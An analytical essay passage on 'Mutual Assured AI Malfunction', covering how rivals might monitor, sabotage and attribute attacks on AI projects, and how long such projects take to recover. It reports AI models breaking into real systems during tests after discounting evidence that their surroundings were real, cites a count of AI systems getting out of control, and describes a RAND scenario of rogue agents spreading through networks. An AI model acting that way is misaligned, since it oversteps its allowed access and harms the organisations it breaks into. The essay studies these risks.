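Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the 2025 volume, argues that uncertainty is the main danger and that the riskiest time is the "pre-AGI zone", when nobody is sure what rivals can do or where they would draw the line. She says AI progress is harder to track than missiles, which can be counted, because it sits in datasets, private code and computing clusters. She compares this zone to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a fast and fairly open move to AGI could be safer than a slow and secretive one,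 partly because AGI could help governments predict how a crisis would unfold.

If Kreps is right, MAIM has a drawback that its proponents rarely discuss. They hope for a standoff that postpones superintelligence by some years, but those years would fall in the zone she considers most dangerous. Her case depends on openness at least as much as on speed, because she assumes that governments and competing companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks fast competition makes companies cut corners, and it could easily make them more secretive too. Kreps also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Forecasters now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, so the zone may be much shorter than she thought, without being any clearer.

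### What anyone could tell in late 2026

A foreign intelligence service trying to apply the recursion line in late 2026 would have had many public reports to draw on. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A senior figure at the lab later said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November.

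The two statements may be compatible. The gains could have come after the October report, or AI could be doing a lot of work that only keeps progress from slowing. But an outsider who read only one statement would get a very different impression from someone who read only the other.

In November, OpenAI published evidence that looked more dramatic, the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

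One would expect an acceleration like that if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but it has other possible explanations. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the acceleration is mostly OpenAI catching up. gw doesn't insist that this happened, only that it should be the default explanation.

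METR had credited AI with perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of posts that began in 2024, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI's rate of improvement on a broad capability index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with graded results). Nobody attributed that to AI assistants. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models.

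Both explanations are needed to cover the evidence. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so nostalgebraist's account can't explain OpenAI's loss curve, and gw's account covers only OpenAI. Two separate coincidences are less convincing than one cause, but they are quite possible at companies that copy each other's methods.

Studying researchers' productivity directly hasn't settled the question. METR (2026) noted in July that it is very hard to run an experiment that accurately compares researchers with and without AI. Self-reports from two sources ranged from about twice to about four times normal output, and both sources urged caution. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents more than doubled individual researchers'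 productivity. A company whose researchers are twice as productive still may not progress twice as fast, because they share the same chips for experiments. The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), summarizes the problem.

A foreign intelligence service could have been fairly confident that the leading American companies had unreleased models better than their public ones, and that OpenAI's pretraining had improved unusually fast since February. It could not have been confident about the cause. The cause matters because the red line is a recursion, which means that AIs are doing the research, and loss curves and test scores measure what the research produces regardless of who does it.

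The evidence also came late. OpenAI published its data about nine months after the bend in the curve, and *AI 2027* puts only four months between a superhuman researcher and superintelligence. A good spy could have obtained the figures sooner, but even OpenAI's own staff would have needed a few more models to tell a new trend from one unusually good result.

A figure like Google DeepMind's 88% would be more useful to a spy because it measures how much humans still do. Anthropic has proposed that companies track a similar figure, along with how much AI speeds up their research. But the human share would probably fall gradually, and a state would still have to decide whether 30% or 3% counted as crossing the line.

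### A number for a red line

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss data partly to propose such a line. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their AIs well enough. He meant this for companies, but states looking for a red line might well be attracted to it, because loss is a single number that a developer can measure before the later training that may make a model dangerous.

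Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes the company's loss curve and explains why it is a poor basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces, three successive Claude models from 2024 and 2025 have the same loss, 0.279, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model but scores 12 points lower on the index, so a state that relied on loss as a warning sign would have been more worried about the weaker model.

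Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't choose products by their loss. A broad capability score is harder to understate, because the company would have to make its product worse or lie. This reasoning is sensible for companies with customers, but a secret government project has no customers and has strong reasons to look slow.

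Still, these disclosures improved visibility, and no government had to threaten anyone to get them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety standards outweighed that. A company that started to fear sabotage might stop publishing just when a rival most wanted the information.

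### Spies who get caught, and inspectors who might come

*AI 2027* assumes that China is well informed at first. In early 2027, the only people who know Agent-2's full abilities are a small circle at OpenBrain, a few dozen American officials and the many Chinese spies who have worked inside the company for years. Britain, a close American ally, still does not know in May. But new security clearances leave China with a single spy, who is caught through wiretaps on employees in August. The last reports to Beijing describe Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, arrives in September. China therefore loses its source inside OpenBrain at about the time the company crosses what MAIM would treat as the line.

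The MAIM proposal assumes nearly the reverse. It expects spying to be easy at first, then rivals to admit inspectors, and eventually technology to improve the inspections. For the first stage to last, companies have to remain easy to spy on. Barnett and Scher describe the narrow range of security this requires, good enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but bad enough for a rival state to see what is going on and interfere. No company aims for that. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its models' weights better. The delay might reassure Beijing if it could be confirmed, but better security would make confirming it harder.

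Most of the tools for inspection are still proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Open Skies Treaty as their model, under which countries let each other fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over their territory. For AI, they suggest chips that report their own location by timing signals from known landmarks. This would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to show which country a chip is in but not what it is doing. To check how chips are used, they propose AI inspectors that would read a project's code on site and report only whether it was obeying the rules. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible, and Hendrycks and Khoja later described the early work on verification as promising. Arnold worries that such tools may not exist until after someone has passed the thresholds they are meant to monitor.

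The closest thing to a working inspection of capability is an arrangement between AI companies and outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's and could test unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested waiting some days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. Either measure would be valuable in a treaty. Embedded evaluators could observe capabilities that satellites can't, and a waiting period would give rivals a definite event to watch for, although a few days would add little to their warning time. But both measures are voluntary, and admitting a rival's evaluator is a much larger concession than admitting one of your own choosing.

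States could also try to lengthen the warning time. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centres or chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships after the Washington treaty of 1922. But if AIs that can automate research already exist, a country might be able to break out quickly even with few chips. Countries might therefore have to delete those AIs and go back to weaker ones, which Barnett and Scher think would be difficult to verify.

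## Attribution: whether the victim knows it was attacked, and by whom

When a government sabotages a rival's AI project, the rival has to work out whether the trouble in its data centre was an attack and, if so, who was behind it. After a missile strike, only the second question is likely to need much work, but with an AI project the first may be harder.

### Bad luck or an enemy

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it safe to presume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because US sensors are too good and very few countries could mount such a raid. He is less confident about smaller attacks. The possible targets he lists include data centres, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them, and many of the ways to attack these don't involve bombing.

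AI projects also go wrong without sabotage. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, so a weak result isn't suspicious in itself. gw reads OpenAI's loss curve as showing that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years before it fixed the problem. Nothing suggests that anyone sabotaged OpenAI in those years, but sabotage might have produced much the same curve.

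Suppose that 20% of large training runs disappoint for ordinary reasons, that sabotage spoils 90% of the runs it hits, and that investigators start out believing there is a 5% chance that a rival interfered with this one. After a disappointing result, that chance rises to about 19%, so bad luck is still far more likely. In a crisis, the investigators might start at 30% instead. The same disappointing run then makes sabotage about 66% likely, although nothing about the failure itself has changed. (All these numbers are invented.)

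MAIM would deliberately raise the initial estimate of how likely a failure is to be sabotage. Its proponents want every government to understand that a bid for dominance invites sabotage, and a company that takes this seriously will suspect sabotage whenever a training run fails. That might strengthen deterrence for a while, because saboteurs would get credit for failures they didn't cause, but they would also be blamed for those failures.

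Engineers can investigate by repeating part of the run on other machines to see whether it fails again. But this uses scarce compute, and a second failure could come from either an accidental bug in the code or one planted deliberately.

### Who is being deterred

Wildeford and Delaney see weak attribution as a problem for MAIM. They expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's communication patterns, coding style and operational habits, which would make an attack easier to deny. They also raise the possibility that AI systems themselves become the attackers, with command structures so spread out that attribution is impossible. It isn't obvious whom a government should punish for such an attack.

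Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even untraceable sabotage can deter a project.

The two pairs mostly discuss deterring different people. Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a government planning a bid for superintelligence. It needs to estimate the chance that its project will survive, and it can do that without knowing who might attack. If three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of stopping the project, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%.

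Attribution matters once the victim wants to deter saboteurs, because it can't punish an attacker it can't identify. Mueller writes that an adversary who expects to stay hidden may be very hard to deter with threats of retaliation, a problem familiar from cyber deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney's worry is a good one, but it gives more reason to doubt that the victim can protect itself than to doubt MAIM.

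Weak attribution therefore favours the saboteur over the project, and under MAIM the saboteur is the enforcer. Mueller calls better attribution "unequivocally desirable" because he is asking how a country can protect its AI development. MAIM's supporters have reason to be less keen, because a country that could always identify its attacker could deter sabotage by threatening terrible punishment and keep racing.

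But anonymous enforcement has a drawback that Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss. A government that doesn't know who is attacking it can't ask what would make the attacks stop. It may not know whether the attacker objects to an intelligence recursion, wants a commercial advantage or is just hostile. Stopping the project is only worthwhile if the attacks stop too, and a state with three possible attackers could satisfy one and still be attacked by the other two.

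### A warning that nobody recognises

Hendrycks and Khoja also want mild sabotage to work as a warning. They propose that states step up their interventions gradually to convey growing discomfort and a willingness to go further.

Sabotage works as a warning only if the victim sees that the damage was deliberate, knows who did it and connects it with its own actions at the time. A covert attack can be mistaken for equipment trouble, as Stuxnet was for a while in Iran's nuclear programme, and then it fails as a warning. A victim that does recognise the warning also knows whom to retaliate against, though research on past cyberattacks gives some reason to think that many victims don't retaliate.

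If a victim recognises only one covert attack in five, a state would need to carry out eleven attacks to have a 90% chance that the victim notices at least one. The victim would then presumably re-examine its old failures and might find the others. The attacks would look like a long secret campaign, even though the attacker intended them as a mild first step.

The attacker may also misread the victim's lack of response. If the project carries on as before, the attacker may conclude that the victim is ignoring its warnings and escalate to an overt cyberattack. But if the victim never noticed the earlier, milder sabotage, it had no chance to back down, and it will see the cyberattack as a first strike made without warning.

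One solution would be for the attacker to admit the sabotage privately. A message between leaders could deliver the warning and spare the victim some of the public pressure to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja favour continual communication between states, which could include such messages, but they don't explicitly propose them. The victim could leak the message. It might also doubt it, since a state could easily make itself look dangerous by claiming credit for an accidental hardware failure. A sceptical victim would ask for proof, which would probably reveal how the attacker got in.

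Mueller advises states against clandestine preventive attacks on a serious adversary unless they are confident that the attack is worthwhile and are ready for exposure or escalation. MAIM's supporters should apply that test even to the lowest steps on the escalation ladder, because how mild those steps prove to be depends on how the victim reacts when it discovers them.

### One failed run, three explanations

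In a hypothetical case, an American company is three months into its largest training run when the new model starts performing worse than its smaller predecessor. Chinese saboteurs have sabotaged the run to warn the company that it was getting too close to recursive self-improvement.

If the company takes the failure for an accident, its engineers go back to the last good saved copy, replace the machines they suspect and restart the run. They lose six weeks, and nobody tells Washington. Beijing learns that the run has resumed and takes this as a refusal, which strengthens the case of the officials who had said mild measures wouldn't work.

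If investigators correctly blame China, the warning has reached its target, but it may not have the intended effect. The president could slow the project down, protest privately or retaliate. The company would almost certainly tighten security and might move its most important work to fewer, better protected sites. Chinese intelligence would then see less of the project just when China was most worried about it.

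If China sabotaged an American AI project, the evidence might point to Russia, perhaps because the saboteurs imitated Russian methods. Russia would be a plausible suspect because its own AI programme is weak and it has reason to fear being left behind. Washington would then punish Moscow, which would truthfully deny involvement and may retaliate in kind. China would learn that it can sabotage American AI and have another country punished for it. The United States might even share its findings with China, believing that Russia had targeted both countries.

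Suppose a failure in an American AI project was an accident. If the United States recognizes this, no further harm follows. But if it blames Chinese sabotage and retaliates, it attacks a country that has done nothing. China's truthful denial would not settle the matter, because China would also deny involvement if it were guilty. To China, the American "reprisal" would look like the start of a campaign to win the race by force.

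How confident a government should be before it retaliates depends on the benefit of punishing the right country and the harm of punishing the wrong one. Suppose retaliating against China brings 20 units of benefit if China is guilty, because it discourages the next attack, and does 60 units of harm if China is innocent. Retaliation then makes sense only if the government is more than 75% confident that China is guilty. In the earlier example, even during the crisis, the chance that any sabotage had occurred was only 66%. If there is an 80% chance that China was responsible for any sabotage that did occur, the chance that China sabotaged the project is only about 53%. A careful government would not retaliate at that level of confidence, so a third country that wanted the two leaders to damage each other would have to plant fairly convincing evidence against China.

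Leaders who expect another attack within days may not be that careful.

### Rogue agents and the National Security Council

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which players took the roles of top members of the US National Security Council and faced a larger version of this problem. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. About a third were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

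In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

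In all four runs, the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, and the response they wanted depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act quickly to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading. They thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

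Players in every run suggested that the government invest in attributing AI-enabled attacks faster. They also wanted ways to trace an agent to its origin or owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and they wanted the government to agree with China in advance on a back channel for discussing rogue AI. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

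RAND designed the first turn around an unknown culprit, so the players predictably asked who did it. The more informative result is that the possible answers called for opposite policies towards China. The exercise made attribution easier than it would be in reality, because the players got a definite answer after a week. But a spoiled training run kills nobody, so a government investigating one would be under less pressure to act before it had an answer.

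The players did identify steps that seemed sensible whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. Such steps are harder to find when the target is an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival may see hardening AI development against sabotage as a drastic escalation, so better protection could alarm even a country that had nothing to do with the attack.

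### Intrusions that no government ordered

By the autumn of 2026, real AI agents had broken into outside systems, though on a much smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

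In June, an OpenAI model similarly entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to the company's account as relayed in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. The Australian government did not hear of the breach until September, according to the magazine *Information Age*.

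If the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry or AI company, investigators might well have traced the intrusion to the American company's servers but still not known whether anyone in Washington had wanted it to happen. The true explanation, that a model had gone outside its test, is also one that a saboteur might invent, and three months of silence would have made it harder to believe.

Unlike in Wildeford and Delaney's swarm, the companies in these cases could check their own records and say what had happened. A rival government would have to trust their account or ask for the records, which the companies would be reluctant to hand over because they could reveal a good deal about how the models work.

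The confusion can also help a guilty state, because the more often agents really escape from tests, the more believably it can blame its own deliberate sabotage on an escaped agent. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, cites a count by the British organisation CLTR of 1,664 incidents of AI systems getting out of control by August, including 306 in July. Most of these presumably had nothing to do with foreign governments, but a saboteur could point to them as precedents.

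AI can also mislead investigators. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* covers a CNN report that the United States nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026 because of an AI system's mistake. In 虎嗅网's retelling, a military intelligence analyst used a chatbot, which produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the story is accurate, a government that used similar tools to investigate a failed training run could get a confident but wrong answer about who caused it.

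### The US–China incident channel

A week after CNN's story, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. A writer for 虎嗅网 suspects that the near-boarding prompted the channel, but neither government has linked the two. According to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), a newspaper report from just before the summit, the planned hotline was meant to help the two sides reach a common understanding of risks such as runaway agents. A rival could mistake such events for sabotage.

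The public knows little about how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Two days later, 虎嗅网 described the channel as still a concept. The two sides had not settled who would decide what counted as a serious threat to national security, and China did not want the United States to define the threshold alone.

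The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that by 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was promising a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either government should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen soon afterwards. According to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

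Earlier channels between the United States and China have a poor record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations for the new one, reports that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a U.S. and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the defence telephone link need 48 hours' notice, and China did not use the link during the 2023 balloon incident. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more hopeful. They point to the two militaries' regular talks on maritime safety as evidence that such contacts can last if meetings are routine, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

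If the channel does work, it could make an innocent explanation much easier to believe, provided the explanation comes early. A saboteur has little reason to report an intrusion that the victim hasn't noticed, so a government that says one of its companies' agents has escaped is more credible if it calls before the victim complains.

Covert sabotage would undermine a hotline between the two governments. If a state had just spoiled a rival's training run and the rival called to ask about it, the state would have to lie or refuse to answer. If the rival later found out, it would have less reason to believe what it was told in the next call about a genuine accident. The governments could try to agree that the hotline doesn't cover deliberate attacks, but then refusing to answer would almost amount to admitting one.

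Delay is a more ordinary problem, because a government can't warn a rival about an escaped agent until the company that runs the agent has noticed and told the government. If Washington had learned of the Medicare breach only when Canberra did, its warning would have come about three months late, even with a hotline.

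## Recovery: how long sabotage would set an AI project back

Sabotage achieves little if the rival's project is back on course within a week, even if the saboteur is never caught. Recovery time is hard to measure in a race because the project would otherwise have kept advancing during the repairs. It is easier to ask about delay, which is how much later the project reaches some milestone than it would have without the attack.

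Sabotage can delay a project for much more or less time than the repairs take. A company that moves its work elsewhere might lose only three weeks, even if its damaged building is out of use for a year. But the delay might outlast the repairs if investigators keep the machines off while they look for further tampering.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage of a destabilising project as relatively easy, but the delays it causes could range from hours to years.

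### Saved copies, weights and ideas

Large training runs often stop for ordinary reasons, such as failed chips, so developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model. If an attack only interrupts the run, the developer loses the work done since the last copy, perhaps a few hours' worth, plus the time the machines are down.

Secretly spoiling the run sets the project back further. If engineers notice a problem ten days after the tampering began and need two weeks to find the cause, they will have lost 24 days when they go back to the last good copy of the model. If they notice only when they test the finished model, they may lose the whole run.

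MIRI expects sabotage of a training run to cause a small setback. Developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining, so they could plausibly notice interference long before the run ended. This seems right for crude interference. Subtler tampering might go unnoticed for longer, but if it barely affects measured performance, it may not slow the project much either.

Spare copies protect finished weights from sabotage, but they also give spies more chances to steal them. A company that is very worried about theft may therefore keep fewer of them, leaving it more exposed to sabotage. Research ideas may improve during an outage, because engineers who have lost a data centre can spend some of the time working out how to build a better model.

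### Chips, power and factories

Destroyed chips are a bigger problem, since other buyers want the same replacements. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Haranas (2026) quotes Justin Copie, the head of a company that works with Amazon's cloud business, on how scarce computing capacity already is. A government could take chips from other companies, much as the White House plans to do in *AI 2027*. The favoured project would then recover quickly, leaving everyone else short of chips.

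Power equipment can take longer to replace than chips. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in the mid-2020s American buyers often waited two years or more for one. An owner with a spare, or a government willing to divert one from another building site, would wait much less.

Chip factories take even longer to replace. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Losing a factory would slow the growth of computing power over the following years, but data centres that already have their chips could keep running. The loss would therefore matter a great deal in a long race but very little to a project six months from superintelligence. The supply chain is fragile, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but attacking it may take effect too late to stop the sudden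 bid for dominance they fear most.

Epoch AI found that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. A huge site in Abu Dhabi is on a similar schedule, as construction began in 2025 and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the cost of its one-gigawatt first phase at $30 billion. Rebuilding might be faster, because the owner already has the land and, unless the attack destroyed it, the grid connection.

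### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, gave the first good evidence on how long a bombed data centre stays out of use. In early March, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, led to water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026).

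At the end of April, Amazon expected to need several months to restore its cloud services in the Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). That estimate was too optimistic for part of the system. On 15 September, six and a half months into the outage, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati "availability zones", groups of data centres meant to fail independently of one another. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that Amazon could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates. The company was working on replacing the infrastructure but gave no completion date.

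Amazon's customers recovered much better than its buildings. Haranas reports that, according to the company, most had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports Amazon's explanation that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what its regional services could withstand. A customer who kept a second copy in another Bahrain zone, rather than in another region, could therefore have lost both.

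This case gives some support to both sides of the MAIM debate. A few drones disabled large buildings for over half a year, as Hendrycks and colleagues would expect. But most of Amazon's customers moved elsewhere, which fits Wildeford and Delaney's earlier argument that a developer could rebuild a data centre or move its training to another one.

An AI developer would probably find moving harder than a company that needs only a little server space for its website, because a frontier training run needs a large block of closely linked AI chips that few sites can spare. But a government racing for superintelligence would have far more reason to rebuild quickly than Amazon did in the middle of a war. Amazon did not say how much of the wait came from the damage and how much from the danger of further attacks.

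The strikes don't show whether MAIM works as a deterrent, because the war was already under way and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, not to slow an AI project.

### Burying data centres or spreading them out

An owner could try to avoid such losses by building underground, though Hendrycks and Khoja think the size and heat of frontier data centres would make this difficult. If building underground took three to five times as long, a two-year project would take six to ten years. Even if it took only twice as long, a data centre begun in December 2026 would open around the end of 2030, about three years after the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers.

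The Emirates began reconsidering their plans soon after the attacks. According to The Straits Times, the Abu Dhabi site was meant to grow into a five-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometres. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and backup power, and they might put some facilities underground. They were considering storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

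Data centres already operate in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe, so burial is possible on some scale. But the Emirati mountain sites seem to be meant for a small, especially valuable part of the data, while the first phase of the campus goes ahead above ground with extra protection. That fits Hendrycks and Khoja's view that burying everything is impractical. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the project's cost or schedule.

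Spreading out looks like the easier protection. Suppose a company has five equal sites and loses one for 18 months. If its progress depended entirely on compute, it would lose a fifth of that time, or 3.6 months. If compute accounts for only half of AI progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, the delay is closer to 1.8 months. (This leaves out the trouble of moving any training run that was under way at the lost site.)

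In *AI 2027*, China has 60% of its AI compute at Tianwan. By the same calculation, losing Tianwan for 18 months would set China back five to eleven months.

These delays also build up slowly. After three months, the company with five sites has lost at most 18 days. To stop a project that is almost finished, an attacker would have to know which sites were doing the decisive work and hit them. Wildeford and Delaney expect this to get harder, because cloud computing and new ways of training across several locations are making AI projects less dependent on any single site.

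### Delay against lead

How much a three-month delay matters depends on how far ahead the victim was. It would put a state that was two months ahead of the saboteur one month behind. A state that was twelve months ahead would still lead by nine months, and would probably want to retaliate.

America's real lead may be nearer the longer of these. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the lead is usually somewhat shorter than that, a delay of several months to the American project might let China catch up, but a 12-month lead would require a delay of a year. Delaney's forecast of Chinese sabotage included only attacks that set America back at least six months, which looks like a sensible threshold.

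Amodei also wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This makes sabotage a good deal harder, because delaying the leading company sets its country back by no more than that company's lead over the next one. Suppose the second-best American company is two months behind the best, and China is eight months behind the best. If China sets the leader back by a year, the second company takes over and the United States still leads by six months.

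To draw level, China would have to set back every American company that was less than eight months behind the leader. This is another reason to take seriously RAND's objection that there are too many targets. But sabotaging the leader would also hold back the second company if, having seen what happened, it decided to stop short of the same red line.

A saboteur might also be trying to gain time for negotiations rather than to catch up. A three-month delay would then be equally useful however large the rival's lead was. But it would help only if both governments used the time to negotiate, and a government whose data centre has just been destroyed may not make that a priority.

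### When a month is worth more

All this arithmetic is only valid if a month is a fixed amount of progress, which would stop being true in an intelligence recursion. Suppose the first state to build an AI that can take over research then progresses at ten times the ordinary speed. With a two-month lead, it would do 20 months' worth of ordinary research before its rival built such an AI.

Suppose sabotage delays the leader by three months just before it gets there. The rival arrives first and has done ten months' worth of ordinary research by the time the victim arrives. The three-month delay has shifted the balance by 30 months' worth of research.

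The main reply to critics who dismiss short delays is that once research accelerates, a small gap in time may be a large gap in capability. A defender of MAIM makes this point in a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article. By the same reasoning, a state with a small lead might be terrified of sabotage that would hardly have bothered it a year earlier.

Sabotage doesn't help much against a large lead. A state with a twelve-month lead would be 120 months of ordinary research ahead by the time its rival automated research, and sabotage would reduce this to 90. If recursive self-improvement takes four months to produce superintelligence, as in *AI 2027*, the leader reaches superintelligence before its rival has automated research, with or without the attack.

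Faster AI research also changes which kind of damage sets a project back most. AI could help engineers find the fault in a spoiled training run much faster, but at least at first it can't do much to speed up the delivery of a power transformer or the construction of a building. If research at a site runs at ten times the ordinary speed, a three-month repair loses 30 months of ordinary research, unless the work can move elsewhere. A state choosing between hackers and missiles would therefore find missiles more tempting as AI improved. This is a problem for MAIM, whose supporters hope that states will rarely need to escalate that far.

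### Six weeks that cost two or three days

Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported a median estimate, from the AI Futures Project's model, that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The reason is probably that only the pretraining of one model had to wait, while the rest of Anthropic's research continued. Researchers could keep running experiments and improving the later stages of training, presumably using some of the chips that pretraining would have occupied. When the run starts, it can use whatever they have learned in the meantime, so the model should be better than if it had been trained on schedule.

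Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but he was comparing it with the gaps between companies. Losing six weeks of pretraining would matter to a company that is two months ahead. Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive, which depends on much more than when one run starts.

Sabotage that delayed a project by six weeks would probably do more harm than this. Anthropic picked a time that suited it, kept all its chips and knew nothing was broken. A victim of sabotage may lose the hardware its researchers need for experiments, and may have to stop trusting its software until investigators have checked it. The attacker also chooses the timing, and would naturally pick a moment that is bad for the victim.

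The estimate still gives reason to doubt that spoiling a single training run would hold a rival back much. If the researchers move to other work and most of the chips stay in use, a six-week interruption to pretraining could delay the project by far less than six weeks.

Lifland's other estimates suggest that frequent small delays set a project back further. Amodei proposed a waiting period for new models, and Anthropic is trying one of 14 days. If Anthropic kept it throughout the period of accelerating progress, it would delay fully automated AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60–90 days, which Amodei suggested as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Lifland calls these figures highly uncertain, and the calculation for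 the longer wait generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

A 14-day wait delays an AI project several times as much as a six-week pause in pretraining if the wait is repeated for each new model. Each wait keeps a new model out of the research that would produce the next one, so the delays accumulate. A pause in pretraining doesn't stop models from being used in that research.

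### One strike or many

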